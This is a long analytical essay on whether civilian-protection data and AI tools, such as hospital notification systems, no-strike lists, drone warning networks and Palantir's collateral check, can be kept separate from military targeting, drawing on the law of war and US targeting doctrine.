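# Whether civilian-protection uses of military AI can be kept separate from targeting

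## Protection, targeting and what separating them could mean

Armies and aid organisations both collect information about where civilians live, shelter and travel, partly to protect them. The same information can be used in targeting, the process by which an armed force finds, selects, approves and strikes people or objects. An army could use a map of hospitals to avoid bombing them or to strike them. Whether the two uses can be kept separate matters more as armies hand more of the work to software. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a review of six conflicts for the aid organisation Norwegian Refugee Council, found that AI now produces targets faster than human reviewers can validate them. Other AI tools, sometimes inside the same software, look for civilians whom a strike might harm.

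A civilian-protection use means collecting or analysing information to keep civilians and protected sites from harm. Protected sites are places that the law of war shields from attack, such as hospitals, schools and aid warehouses. They can lose that protection, for instance if fighters store weapons in them.

The question concerns four kinds of system. Site lists record where protected sites are. Population maps estimate how many people are in an area. Warning sensors detect approaching aircraft or missiles so people can take shelter. Image-recognition AI searches drone and satellite pictures for civilians, often as part of a decision-support system, software that gathers and ranks information for the people who decide on attacks. Each has a fairly obvious second use. A population map shows which districts have emptied, and an army may treat anyone left there as a fighter. A sensor that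 detects an aircraft in time to warn a village gives an air-defence crew the same warning. The site list is the simplest case, and a single entry shows most of the difficulty.

### A hospital's coordinates, from the ward to the strike planner

Suppose a hospital near a front line decides to tell the warring parties where it is. This example is a composite in which the staff follow practice in Syria, the liaison office is the one in Yemen, and the database and planner are American.

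The record begins with the facility's staff. In March 2018 twelve medical organisations shared the coordinates of 60 health facilities in Syria, but only after the staff of each facility had agreed, according to the Syrian American Medical Society's *SAMS and 11 Other Humanitarian Organizations Share Hospital Coordinates* (2018). At this stage the record's readers are the hospital's managers and the charity that supports them. The record can hold more than coordinates. On its form for Syria, the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) asked for a general description of the site and suggested a satellite screenshot, according to a June 2019 report by The Century Foundation, a US think tank. In its guide to notifying movements in Iraq, OCHA asks for a named contact with telephone numbers and for any armed escort to be listed.

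Hassan Rabea, who managed a surgical hospital in Idlib, thought an attacker would learn very little from being given a hospital's location. He told Abyad (2020), in *To share or not to share?*, that hospitals are large public buildings and that Russian aircraft were overhead all the time. His argument is persuasive for a big hospital in a city. But many Syrian facilities had moved into reinforced basements and caves and stopped displaying the red crescent because they feared attack, as The Century Foundation recounts from UN investigators. The argument is less persuasive for these facilities, because an attacker would learn a good deal from a form giving their location.

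The record goes from the hospital to OCHA. This step is notification, which means telling the parties to a conflict where humanitarian sites and movements are. OCHA's staff can now read the entry, though they do not check that the site is what the form describes. According to *Humanitarian Notification System Refresher 2022* (2023), a set of training slides for aid workers in Yemen, the information stays confidential and goes only to the military coalition's liaison office. The entry can also serve as evidence that the attacker had the coordinates if a bomb later hits the hospital. The twelve organisations in Syria wanted this kind of evidence.

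In Yemen, the liaison office is the Saudi-led coalition's Evacuation and Humanitarian Operations Cell (EHOC), and OCHA's *The Humanitarian Notification System* describes the UN office as the conduit to EHOC. Deconfliction is the military's use of notified information to keep operations away from the notified sites and movements. Aid workers often use "notification" and "deconfliction" interchangeably. *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction* (2022), a US Naval War College study, treats them as distinct processes and found little agreement among the people involved about what the systems are for. The distinction matters because an aid organisation can carry out notification perfectly without the military acting on it.

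Once the liaison office has the record, the hospital has little idea who receives it, which CNA, a US defence research organisation, lists among the standing problems of these systems. An army can pass coordinates to an ally. In Syria, according to the London policy institute Chatham House, OCHA assumed that Russia shared coordinates with the Syrian armed forces, which never joined the arrangement. An army could also use the entries to pressure charities working in opposition areas.

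A no-strike list is a military database of places that forces may not attack without special review. (In Yemen, OCHA also used the name for its own list of notified sites.) The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US instruction that a newer version has since replaced, required these lists to be kept in the Modernized Integrated Database, an intelligence database that also held records of military targets. A hospital carried the category code 43410. Commanders were to pass the list down to every level, so many people could see it. If analysts concluded that fighters had taken over the building, they created a second record with a "hostile" code alongside the hospital code, and the regional command could then move the site from the no-strike list to a target list.

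The last reader is a planner working on a strike near the hospital, which appears as a symbol on the planner's map alongside other operational data. The law on precautions in attack requires attackers to verify targets, minimise civilian harm, warn civilians and cancel unlawful attacks. The planner therefore uses the entry in a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian objects. The planner may then choose a smaller bomb, move the aim point or abandon the strike. The planner may also learn that the hospital lies outside the blast radius and that the strike can go ahead.

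### Separate records, separate software, separate people

People who want protection kept separate from targeting can mean separating the data, the systems or the organisations, and doing one does not ensure the others. Separating data means keeping different records, so that information held by one side does not appear in the other's files. Separating systems means using different software, and separating organisations means putting different people in charge.

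The American no-strike list's data was partly separate from targeting data, and the list had almost none of the other kinds of separation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to keep it distinct from their target lists and to check the lists against each other for discrepancies. But the records were in one database under one commander. A clinic inside a barracks could have the same identification number as the barracks, in which case a category code and a suffix told them apart.

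Yemen looked more like the reverse, with separate organisations holding the same coordinates. OCHA's *No Strike List Guidelines* describe an index of sites that the UN office managed and EHOC acknowledged. Each organisation had its own file, but the coordinates had to match because the purpose was to get them to the coalition.

A third arrangement keeps protection data in separate software but lets it pass into military systems. In 2023, CNA described a planned Human Security Information System, led by USAID, then the US government's aid agency. Aid groups would enter their sites in a tamper-resistant record that only intended parties could read, and the contents would pass directly into military systems over data links that armed forces already use. An army could also do nearly the opposite by giving its civilian-harm analysts their own software and files while leaving them under the officer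 who wants the strike.

Calling a protective system "separate" means little without stating how it is separate, because different kinds of separation guard against different dangers. Separate software does little to restrain an army willing to copy coordinates by hand. Separate management helps an analyst resist pressure to approve a strike, but it does not stop planners from misusing data they already have.

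### What can go wrong

*Hostile use* means using protective information to attack the site or people it was meant to protect. Mark Lowcock, then head of OCHA, raised the possibility at the UN Security Council in May 2019, as The Century Foundation reports. He asked why a charity would give him a hospital's location "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital". Hostile use is hard to prove, because an air force that bombs a notified hospital may have found it with a drone rather than through the notification. The attack alone shows only that notification did not protect the hospital.

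*Target finding* means using protective information to locate fighters or military objects. It can happen without anyone deliberately revealing a military secret. Chatham House gives the example of a notified warehouse that an armed group takes over to store weapons. The aid organisation wants the warehouse off the list, but the army would learn from the deletion that the building's use has changed. One response has been to update the list at regular intervals without giving reasons, so that no single deletion stands out. This presumably works better when many entries are removed at once, since an army with enough drones could inspect every deleted site.

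The *clearance effect* occurs when a protective check makes more strikes possible by classifying them as acceptable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from the software company Palantir that searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The magazine suggests that assurances from such a tool could, in theory, overcome delays in approving targets. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told the magazine that in 2015 planners needed more than 45 days to get some targets in Syria approved because the rules required certainty that no civilians would be harmed.

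Suppose a check halves the expected civilian deaths per strike, from two to one, but the army is so reassured by it that it carries out 30 strikes instead of 10. Total expected deaths rise from 20 to 30, even though the check worked every time. Deptula would not count all the extra strikes as a loss. He argues that restrictive rules once let the Taliban leader Mullah Omar escape, and that people died as a result. Establishing a clearance effect requires knowing which strikes would have happened without the check, and armies rarely publish that.

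*Non-delivery* means that protective information exists but does not reach the people who plan or carry out the strike. *Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (The Global Observatory, 2019) reports that US forces attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), although the US Army had received its coordinates in advance. The law and security forum Just Security describes a 2026 strike in Minab, Iran, for which officers used intelligence data that still labelled a school as part of a military base. Non-delivery can happen without anyone intending to harm civilians.

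The central difficulty is that stricter separation lowers the risks of hostile use, target finding and the clearance effect but raises the risk of non-delivery. Coordinates protect a hospital only if they change what a planner or pilot does, and a barrier that keeps them from someone who would misuse them is liable to keep them from the planner too. Precision is the clearest example. In Articles of War's *Humanitarian Notification Systems & Intentional Attacks Against Hospitals*, Allen Weiner and Bailey Ulbricht of Stanford Law School raise the possibility of obscuring the exact location of sites. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff required no-strike entries to be as accurate as target entries, and a planner needs that accuracy to know whether a hospital is inside the blast radius. Blurring the location by a kilometre would make it about as useless to a planner trying to avoid the hospital as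 to an attacker trying to hit it.

This trade-off depends heavily on the army receiving the list. Withholding the list keeps nothing secret from an army that already knows where every hospital is. Giving it to an army that intends to bomb hospitals doesn't protect them, and only provides some evidence for a later investigation. The dilemma is probably hardest with an army that mostly intends to comply but is hurried, careless or badly organised.

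### Inside targeting, behind a wall, or not at all

CNA makes the main case for putting protective AI inside targeting. Its analysts reviewed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from two decades of military operations. In most, the attackers lacked knowledge about nearby civilians: they had not noticed people near the target, had mistaken civilians for fighters, or had failed to recognise aid work. Targeting staff study the enemy and overlook the civilian environment. CNA therefore wants software that alerts operators when new people approach a target, when the scene has changed since the damage estimate, or when a red cross is visible on a roof. CNA's *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* also calls for site data on operators' own displays. The diagnosis rests on many cases, but the claim that AI would help is a judgement about what might have prevented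 them, which is weaker evidence than a field trial. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who also sees promise in these tools, told Air & Space Forces Magazine of a tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to assess who lives around a target.

Others would restrict how armies use the information. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Humanitarian Notification Systems* advises that any agreement with a warring party should limit the data to the purposes of the notification system. One reason is trust, since staff who suspect that an army uses their forms for intelligence will stop filling them in. Another is neutrality, since an aid organisation that reports military activity near its sites has begun to help one side fight. But such an agreement can only limit how the army uses the data, not whether it has access. The same guidance recommends notifying the army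 of movements a day ahead so that it can include them in its target planning. The aid organisation then depends on the army to respect the limit.

The remaining position is that nobody should build such a system where the recipient acts in bad faith. Chatham House treats good faith as a precondition for notification, and Weiner and Ulbricht warn that without it the systems can supply target lists. MSF acted on this view in Syria in 2016, according to AP's *Syrian gov't not given GPS data of hospital hit by strike*, when it withheld the coordinates of some facilities from the Syrian government and Russia because medical staff feared that sharing them would invite attack. But the twelve organisations that shared their coordinates two years later did not trust those governments either. They expected the attacks to continue and called the decision a last resort, which they hoped would deter attacks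 and give investigators a record.

Anyone who adopts a rule against bad-faith recipients must decide who counts as one, and on what evidence. Weiner and Ulbricht ask whether one deliberate strike is enough or several are needed, and whether an excluded party could earn readmission. If OCHA decides, it risks losing the neutrality that persuades armies to deal with it. If each hospital decides alone, the people deciding may be under pressure from the donors who pay their salaries, as one hospital employee in Idlib told Abyad.

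## What the law of war requires and what it leaves open

An army has a legal duty not to attack hospitals, even if nobody trusts it with a list of them. The main source of that duty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty has no provisions on no-strike lists or targeting software, so lawyers have to infer from more general rules whether an army may, or must, keep protective information separate from targeting.

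### What attackers, defenders and hospitals owe

Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for buildings and other objects. An attacker may strike an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and only if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse where fighters keep rockets passes the test, but it probably fails a month after they have left. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a school, house or place of worship is serving the enemy's military must presume that it is not.

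Article 57 requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Under the rule of proportionality, they must give up an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is a protected site or that the harm would be excessive, and warn civilians in advance unless circumstances prevent it.

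Article 58 requires the side under attack, as far as feasible, to move civilians away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other precautions to protect its civilians. This is the closest the treaty comes to a duty of separation, but it concerns physical distance and does not cover data.

Hospitals have further protection. Article 12 invites the warring parties to tell each other where their fixed medical units are, but a hospital keeps its full protection even if nobody has given notice of it. Chatham House takes the same view of aid sites in general, saying that notification is voluntary and has no legal effect. The Saudi-led coalition argued otherwise in 2022, when it defended a strike on a detention facility in Yemen by saying that nobody had given notice of the site. For medical aircraft, Article 29 requires a party that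 receives a flight notification to pass its substance rapidly to the military units concerned. The treaty has no equivalent rule for hospitals, so a hospital's coordinates reach the strike planner only through the general duty to verify.

A hospital loses its protection under Article 13 only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning from the attacker has gone unheeded. Such acts do not necessarily make the hospital a military objective. Chatham House gives the example of fighters in a tunnel who draw electricity from the hospital above them, which is harmful to the enemy but probably does not make the hospital a military objective.

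The duty to warn requires the army to give the hospital information. Chatham House argues that a warning must be detailed enough for the hospital to investigate, so the army has to share some of its intelligence outside the targeting process. In Yemen, one warring party told a medical organisation that fighters had gathered near its facility, and the managers persuaded the fighters to move. Such warnings seem to be rare. Chatham House found no reports of warnings before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar.

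### States outside the treaty

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to it, though their militaries are among those that have done most to put AI into targeting.

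Customary law, which arises from what states generally do out of a sense of legal obligation, binds these states anyway. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published the standard study of customary law in 2005. Its chapter *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) concludes that constant care and feasible precautions are customary duties in both wars between states and civil wars. The finding on civil wars matters a great deal here, because Additional Protocol I mainly covers wars between states, and aid organisations have often sent their coordinates to parties in civil wars.

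Customary law may differ from the treaty on some points. *Sources, Scope and Application of the Law on Legitimate Targets* cautions that the practice of states outside the Protocol often departs from its text, and that the case law of the International Court of Justice gives this practice particular weight. For example, the US Defense Department denied for years in its law of war manual that custom contained a presumption like the one in Article 52(3), and revised the passage only in 2023.

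### Does verification require the two uses to mix?

An attacker needs some information about where the hospitals are to verify that a building is not one of them. ICRC's *Precautionary measures in urban warfare* (2019) concludes that Article 57 obliges commanders to start collecting information about civilians well before they decide on an attack. Its example is sniper fire that may be coming from the roof of a makeshift clinic. Soldiers under fire have no time to find out what the building is, so someone needs to have identified it beforehand. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, proportionality and the choice of precautions depend on intelligence in the same way, and a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the sources behind it.

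On this argument, complete separation would defeat the duty. An army that withheld its hospital map from its strike planners would probably breach Article 57, even if the map were completely accurate, because consulting it was feasible.

But Article 57 does not specify how the information reaches the planner, and it does not require shared software. A separate cell inside the army could hold the list. The planner would send the cell an aim point and a choice of weapon, and the cell might reply that a hospital's perimeter lies 180 metres away and that the staff confirmed the entry last week. The planner could act on that answer without seeing the list. The answer has to include the date and the source, because a reply of only "clear" could rest on an out-of-date record like the one behind the Minab strike.

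To judge proportionality, the cell would also have to know about the other hospitals in the area, and ideally about the power and water lines that supply them. Chatham House points out that damage to a hospital may be proportionate early in a war and excessive later, when fewer other hospitals still work. In May 2025 the World Health Organization reported that only 19 of Gaza's 36 hospitals were operating.

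Cancellation is harder to arrange. A clinic may open beside the target an hour after a commander has approved the strike, and somebody must then connect the new entry on the hospital list with the pending attack. If the planners cannot see that list, the cell has to see the strike list. An army can share pending strikes among its own officers, but it is hard to imagine one sharing them with OCHA, which would compromise its neutrality by accepting them. So the law leaves room for separate records, software and command inside an army, but an outside body could hardly hold the only copy of the hospital list.

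Answering questions one at a time would not keep the list from a determined army either. If the cell would say whether any protected site lay within 500 metres of a given point, an army could cover a city ten kilometres square with 225 evenly spaced questions and learn which parts of it contained protected sites.

When the planner asks also matters. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and examines precautions at each stage. A planner who consults a hospital list only at the last stage can avoid bombing the hospital, but the list will not correct an earlier mistake about whether the targeted person is a fighter.

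Checking a protected site can also produce targeting information, no matter how the files are arranged. Chatham House expects sophisticated armies to check notified sites against their own intelligence, partly to comply with the law. A drone sent to confirm that a building is still a hospital will also film any fighters at its door.

### Using notified information to find targets

No article of Additional Protocol I forbids an army from looking for targets in the information that aid organisations send it. If an air force uses a hospital's coordinates to bomb the hospital, the unlawful act is the attack, which would be just as unlawful if a drone had found the building.

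Using notifications to find targets is a different case. Suppose an army watches a notified warehouse, sees an armed group carry rockets into it, and strikes. The warehouse has become a military objective, and the strike is lawful if the army takes the required precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Or suppose the army studies an aid convoy's notified route, works out which checkpoints must have agreed to let it through, and attacks the fighters at one of them after the convoy has gone. The aid organisation has unintentionally helped to locate those fighters, but it would struggle to name a rule that the army broke by using the notification this way.

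The drafters did restrict the use of information in a few related cases. Medical aircraft may not collect or transmit intelligence. Nobody may force medical workers to give the enemy information about their patients if the workers believe it would harm those patients. Article 18 reserves certain signals for medical units and transports and allows their use only for identification. This rule looks most like a limit on reuse, but it does not cover lists of coordinates, and it seems aimed at people who might transmit the signals falsely.

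A lawyer could argue that the duty of constant care prohibits an army from mining hospitals' notifications for targeting. Chatham House reads that duty as covering all military operations and harms well beyond death and injury, including lost access to medical care. If hospitals find out that an army is mining their notifications, they will stop sending them, and the army will then hit more hospitals by mistake. A careful commander should foresee this. The argument is reasonable, but accepting it would turn a general duty into a specific ban that states never wrote down.

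Other norms do little to fill this gap. A demand for good faith gives aid organisations a reason to withhold coordinates but is hard for a court to enforce. Neutrality binds the aid organisation, not the army. Data-protection law concerns identifiable people, so it might cover the named contact on a convoy form but not the location of a warehouse. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also does not apply to national-security activities.

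A written agreement could supply the missing limit on how coordinates are used. According to Chatham House, MSF concluded separate agreements in Afghanistan with the Taliban and with the foreign ministry in 2016 and 2017. Such agreements set out what each side understands its obligations to be and whom to call when something goes wrong, and they could easily include a clause restricting the use of coordinates. It is less clear what a charity could do about a breach, apart from refusing to send more coordinates.

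### When software becomes a precaution an army must take

Few lawyers doubt that an army may use AI to look for civilians before a strike, but lawyers disagree about whether an army that owns such a tool has to use it.

What the law requires depends on the word "feasible", which lawyers generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. *Precautions Under the Law Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* (Queguiner, 2006) treats feasibility as the limit on the precautions in Article 57. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists factors that may affect feasibility, including the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, the proximity of civilians and the safety of the attacker's troops. The ICRC acknowledges that what these duties mean in practice remains controversial.

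If an army's drones carry software that can flag within two seconds people walking into the target area, an officer who switched it off would find it hard to claim to have done everything feasible. The law professor Peter Margulies has similarly argued that AI that improves awareness of nearby civilians can help armies meet the duty of constant care. Factual support comes from Larry Lewis, who worked on CNA's review of civilian-harm incidents. Most of the attackers in that review did not know enough about the civilians near their targets.

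Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* finds that AI creates no new legal duties but raises the diligence that existing ones demand. One example is a strike on an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without an AI model, a planner can foresee a blackout but has little idea how long it will last. If a model lets the planner estimate which districts will lose power, for how long, and what will happen to the water supply and hospitals, the planner can no longer call that harm unforeseeable and has to weigh it.

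Critics of these systems start from how armies have used them. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) cite reports from Gaza that systems built to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. They warn that speeding up the targeting process encourages staff to rely on unverified output, and they doubt that engineers can build safeguards for proportionality into software. The Gaza reports are weak evidence against a tool that only looks for civilians, because they concern tools that look for targets. The concern about speed is more relevant to such a tool, because an officer with thirty strikes to review in an hour may approve either kind of output without checking it.

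Estimates of harm can also look more exact than they are. Geairon notes that people in war zones improvise repairs and that aid workers use informal routes that are often missing from databases. A model that leaves these out can miss serious harm.

The duty could still arise despite these objections, but they suggest that it should depend on how the tool performs where the army is fighting, compared with what its staff would find without it. Software that misses one family in five could be useful as an extra check before a strike but dangerous as a replacement for the analyst who used to look. An army could also use the software to flag reasons against a strike but never to approve one, which would keep most of the benefit Margulies has in mind and give the critics less to fear.

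The law constrains the clearance effect less. Planners judge proportionality one attack at a time, so an army can comply with the rule in every attack even if the extra strikes raise total civilian deaths. The duty of constant care applies to operations as a whole and might cover the total, but it provides no figure or formula for deciding when the total is too high.

A protective purpose may also spare software some legal scrutiny. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and Assaad and Dorsey argue that this duty also binds states outside the treaty. They describe how the American Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and was repurposed for targeting after its operators experimented with it. They call this "intention creep" and argue that such a change should trigger a new review. Under that rule, a tool approved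 for spotting civilians would need a new review once somebody used it to spot fighters, but the army would first have to notice the change.

### A warning network that also guides air defence

Suppose a network of microphones and volunteer spotters follows incoming drones. A server in a town hall combines their reports and sounds the sirens in villages along the flight path. The server can also send the tracks to an air-defence battery, as some real networks do.

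As long as the server only sounds sirens, it is a civilian object. Article 61 lists warning first among the tasks of civil defence, and Article 62 protects the civilian organisations that carry out those tasks. An air-defence crew may hear the siren too, but this changes little because the crew cannot use the siren to aim, and destroying the server would gain the attacker almost nothing.

Once the battery starts aiming with the tracks, the server's use contributes to military action. If the battery has no good radar of its own, destroying the server would probably also bring a definite military advantage. If the battery has better radar and ignores the feed, destroying the server may not bring that advantage, even though the two are connected. A connection nobody has switched on yet is harder to judge, because "purpose" in Article 52(2) covers intended future use. In each case the attacker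 needs evidence of what the battery does, or is about to do, with the data.

Even then, the whole network does not become a target. Chatham House observes that when fighters misuse a hospital, only the part they are using becomes a military objective. By the same reasoning, the attacker could strike the server and its link to the battery but not every microphone on a farmhouse roof. Putting a microphone on a hospital roof would be a bad idea, since Chatham House counts military observation among the acts that can make a hospital lose its protection. The attacker should also consider that without the sirens, people who would have reached a shelter may die in the next raid, although lawyers disagree about how indirect an effect an attacker must take into account. If jamming the link to the battery would work as well as bombing the town hall, Article 57 favors jamming.

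Civil-defence status might give the network extra time, because under Article 65 the protection ends only after a warning has gone unheeded. Article 65 also allows civil-defence staff to cooperate with soldiers, or even work under military direction, without losing protection. But the cooperation must be on civil-defence tasks, and helping a battery to aim is not one of them. Article 61 also reserves the status for organisations devoted exclusively to civil defence, so an attacker could argue that a permanent feed to the battery disqualifies the network and that no warning is due.

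The people who run the network face a different test from the server. Under the rule the ICRC sets out, an attacker may aim at civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause military harm, has a direct causal link to that harm, and is designed to support one side against the other. An operator who relays bearings to the battery during a raid probably meets all three conditions, and regains protection once that participation ends. A technician who replaces broken microphones is too far removed from the shot, so an attacker may not aim at the technician. But a strike on the server could still lawfully kill a technician standing next to it if the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

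Volunteer spotters are the difficult case. A villager reports a drone on a phone app to get the neighbours into the cellar, and within seconds the report may be helping a gunner aim. Under the ICRC's guidance, people do not count as participants in hostilities if they are wholly unaware of their role. Many spotters will know, or at least suspect, that their reports help gunners, and an attacker watching from a distance cannot tell which spotters are aware of this.

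That uncertainty gives the defending government a reason to keep the sirens and the battery on separate feeds, and Article 58 arguably requires it to do so where feasible, the same limit that applies under Article 57. A government that can afford a second set of sensors has little excuse for exposing its spotters. A poorer one may answer that the shared feed lets the battery bring down drones that would otherwise have hit the villages. The treaty gives no method for comparing the lives the shared feed saves with the lives it puts at risk.

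## Civilian-protection checks inside targeting software

US military doctrine makes civilian-protection checks part of the targeting process rather than keeping them separate, and the people who carry out the checks answer to the commander who approves the strike. Palantir has built some of these checks into software that targeting staff use. The published parts of the doctrine show where each check comes in the process and what it leaves out, but outsiders can see much less of how staff apply the doctrine in a war.

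### Six phases and a depot near a school

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main US targeting manual, divides the work into six phases. Suppose analysts propose a strike on a weapons depot at the edge of a town, and a school stands 180 metres from the aim point.

In the first phase the commander sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying a target. In the second, analysts study the depot, work out what destroying it would achieve and rank it against other targets. In the third they compare ways of attacking it, which can include electronic interference as well as bombs. The commander approves the target and assigns forces in the fourth phase, and a unit plans and carries out the mission in the fifth. In the sixth, analysts assess the results and decide whether to strike the depot again.

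Much of the protective work comes in phase two. Analysts compare the depot with the no-strike list, military lawyers advise on whether it is a lawful target, and civil affairs officers advise on protected sites nearby. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, under another US manual a target's electronic folder was expected to contain at least minimal notes on collateral damage before intelligence agencies vetted it. Staff check the latest no-strike list again shortly before the attack, because in a 2015 instruction the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to verify every target against it.

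All of this depends on having enough time. The six phases describe deliberate targeting, in which staff plan strikes on targets they already know about. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, an analysis by a US government watchdog group, notes that the manual requires the same rigour in both. But for urgent strikes, the 2015 instruction allowed a "field" damage estimate, which a forward observer or aircrew would typically give by voice. The Joint Chiefs called this a degraded method that increased the risk.

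The lawyers and civil affairs officers advise the commander, who decides. This fits the law on precautions, which puts the duty on whoever plans or decides on an attack. It also means the officer who wants the depot destroyed judges whether the danger to the school is acceptable.

### How a site gets onto the no-strike list, and off it

Under the 2015 instruction, a regional command began its no-strike list by searching the military's intelligence database for a core set of category codes for sites such as hospitals, schools, refugee camps, dams, prisons and religious sites. Government agencies, allies and outside groups could then propose additions, and the Joint Chiefs warned commands to expect some by fax, phone or email. An intelligence office checked each proposal, but a command could list an unverified site immediately if it seemed to be in danger.

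A useful proposal gave the site's perimeter, the number of people who worked there and, if known, their schedules. If the site is a school near a depot, a planner can use the schedule to strike the depot at night, when the school is empty, but a hostile reader could use it to learn when the school is full.

The Joint Chiefs also required intelligence staff to use any existing target list to set priorities for finding and reviewing protected sites. This is sensible when analysts are few, since a clinic beside a likely target is in more danger than one fifty kilometres away. But it makes the map of protected sites depend on the target list, and someone who obtained the map could perhaps guess from its best-covered districts where the army expected to strike. Where there was no target list or other designated search area, staff worked through cities in order of importance and size, and places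 with fewer than 20,000 people came last. A village clinic might therefore wait a long time to be added unless somebody proposed it.

The regional commander or a delegate normally had to approve removing a site. The instruction made exceptions when intelligence confirmed military use and the strike was urgent, or when troops were taking fire from the site. If a site showed no sign of returning to civilian use within 12 months, the command was supposed to work with intelligence staff to delete the protective record and leave only the military one. Analysts were to keep the deleted site under review, but a hospital that later reopened would get its protective record back only if someone noticed.

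### A damage estimate, one level at a time

Being on the list stops the school from becoming a target, but a planner can still attack the depot with a collateral damage estimate. The 2015 instruction built the estimate around five questions: whether staff had positively identified the target; whether civilians or protected objects were within range of the weapon's effects; whether another weapon or method could spare them; if not, how many casualties the attack would cause; and whether the harm would be excessive and the decision needed to go to a higher commander.

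Analysts answer these questions in up to five levels, each more detailed than the last. At level one, the analyst draws a hazard area around the depot, with a radius large enough for nearly any non-nuclear weapon in the US arsenal. If the area contains nothing protected, the estimate is "low" and the strike can go ahead without tactical restrictions. If the school falls inside, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to level two.

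At level two the analyst considers precision-guided weapons in general, and at level three particular weapons and fuzes. At level four a guided bomb must explode inside the depot or below ground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments. The hazard area usually shrinks with each level, and the analyst stops at the first level where the school lies outside it. If the school is still inside the area at level four, the analyst moves to level five and estimates casualties using tables of population density. A target with both civilian and military uses always goes to level five.

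"Low" is a technical term, and a strike with that rating can still hurt people. At the first three levels, the edge of the hazard area is where a standing, unprotected person has a less than 10% chance of serious wounds. If ten people stood just beyond the edge and each faced a 9% chance, a strike rated "low" would seriously wound about one of them on average. The tables round distances up, which adds some caution.

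The method also has gaps that matter for the depot. It excludes secondary explosions because analysts cannot predict them consistently, although exploding munitions may be the main danger to a school beside a weapons store. It assumes that weapons work as designed. It also leaves out pedestrians and drivers whose presence analysts cannot predict. The photographs behind the estimate could be up to 90 days old, or 180 with a commander's waiver if intelligence showed no sign of change, and a school can open in much less time.

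A more basic problem is that the estimate relies on someone else's identification of the target. The Joint Chiefs reported that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, and CNA's review of incidents also found that misidentification was a common cause. If the "depot" is actually a food warehouse, even a careful estimate of the danger to the school won't protect the people inside the warehouse.

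Until 2018, doctrine also included a casualty cutoff value, and any strike whose estimated casualties exceeded it needed approval from a higher authority. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon in Defense Daily for removing the value, because it had forced commanders to discuss what harm they would accept. The Pentagon replied that its estimates were rigorous and that it routinely updated its method. But a cutoff restrains an army only as long as commanders keep it low. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites reports that the Israeli military raised its threshold in Gaza from one civilian to 15 for each senior Hamas operative.

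The current version of the US instruction dates from July 2024 and may differ in detail. Analysts qualify to make these estimates after five days of training, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026).

### What Palantir's check searches

Palantir's Collateral Concern Check helps answer the second question by automatically searching a chosen radius around a proposed target. The search always includes the global no-strike list. The customer chooses the radius, any further data sets and how many times staff must run the check, Palantir engineer Arnav Jagasia told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

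These settings affect what the checks find. A command could require one check when an analyst first proposes the depot and another just before the strike. If an aid group reports a new clinic in between, only the second check will find it. A command in a hurry could require a single check with a small radius, and its records would still show that staff had checked every target.

The check searches by distance and does not estimate damage. It can show that a school lies within 300 metres of the aim point, but not whether a particular bomb would hurt anyone there. The result also depends on the school's recorded position. A 300-metre search should find a school 180 metres from the aim point. But if the record places the school 200 metres too far out along the same line, the program calculates a distance of 380 metres and misses it. If the 200-metre error is at a right angle to that line, the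 calculated distance is about 269 metres and the program finds the school.

A planner can allow for such errors by adding the largest likely one to the search radius. If records may be wrong by 200 metres, the search has to reach 500 metres to be sure of finding every recorded site within 300. This covers nearly three times the area, so in a city it would probably return nearly three times as many sites, most of them too far away to matter. Staff who have to dismiss dozens of irrelevant warnings a day may start dismissing relevant ones. A larger radius also doesn't help if a school is missing from the data.

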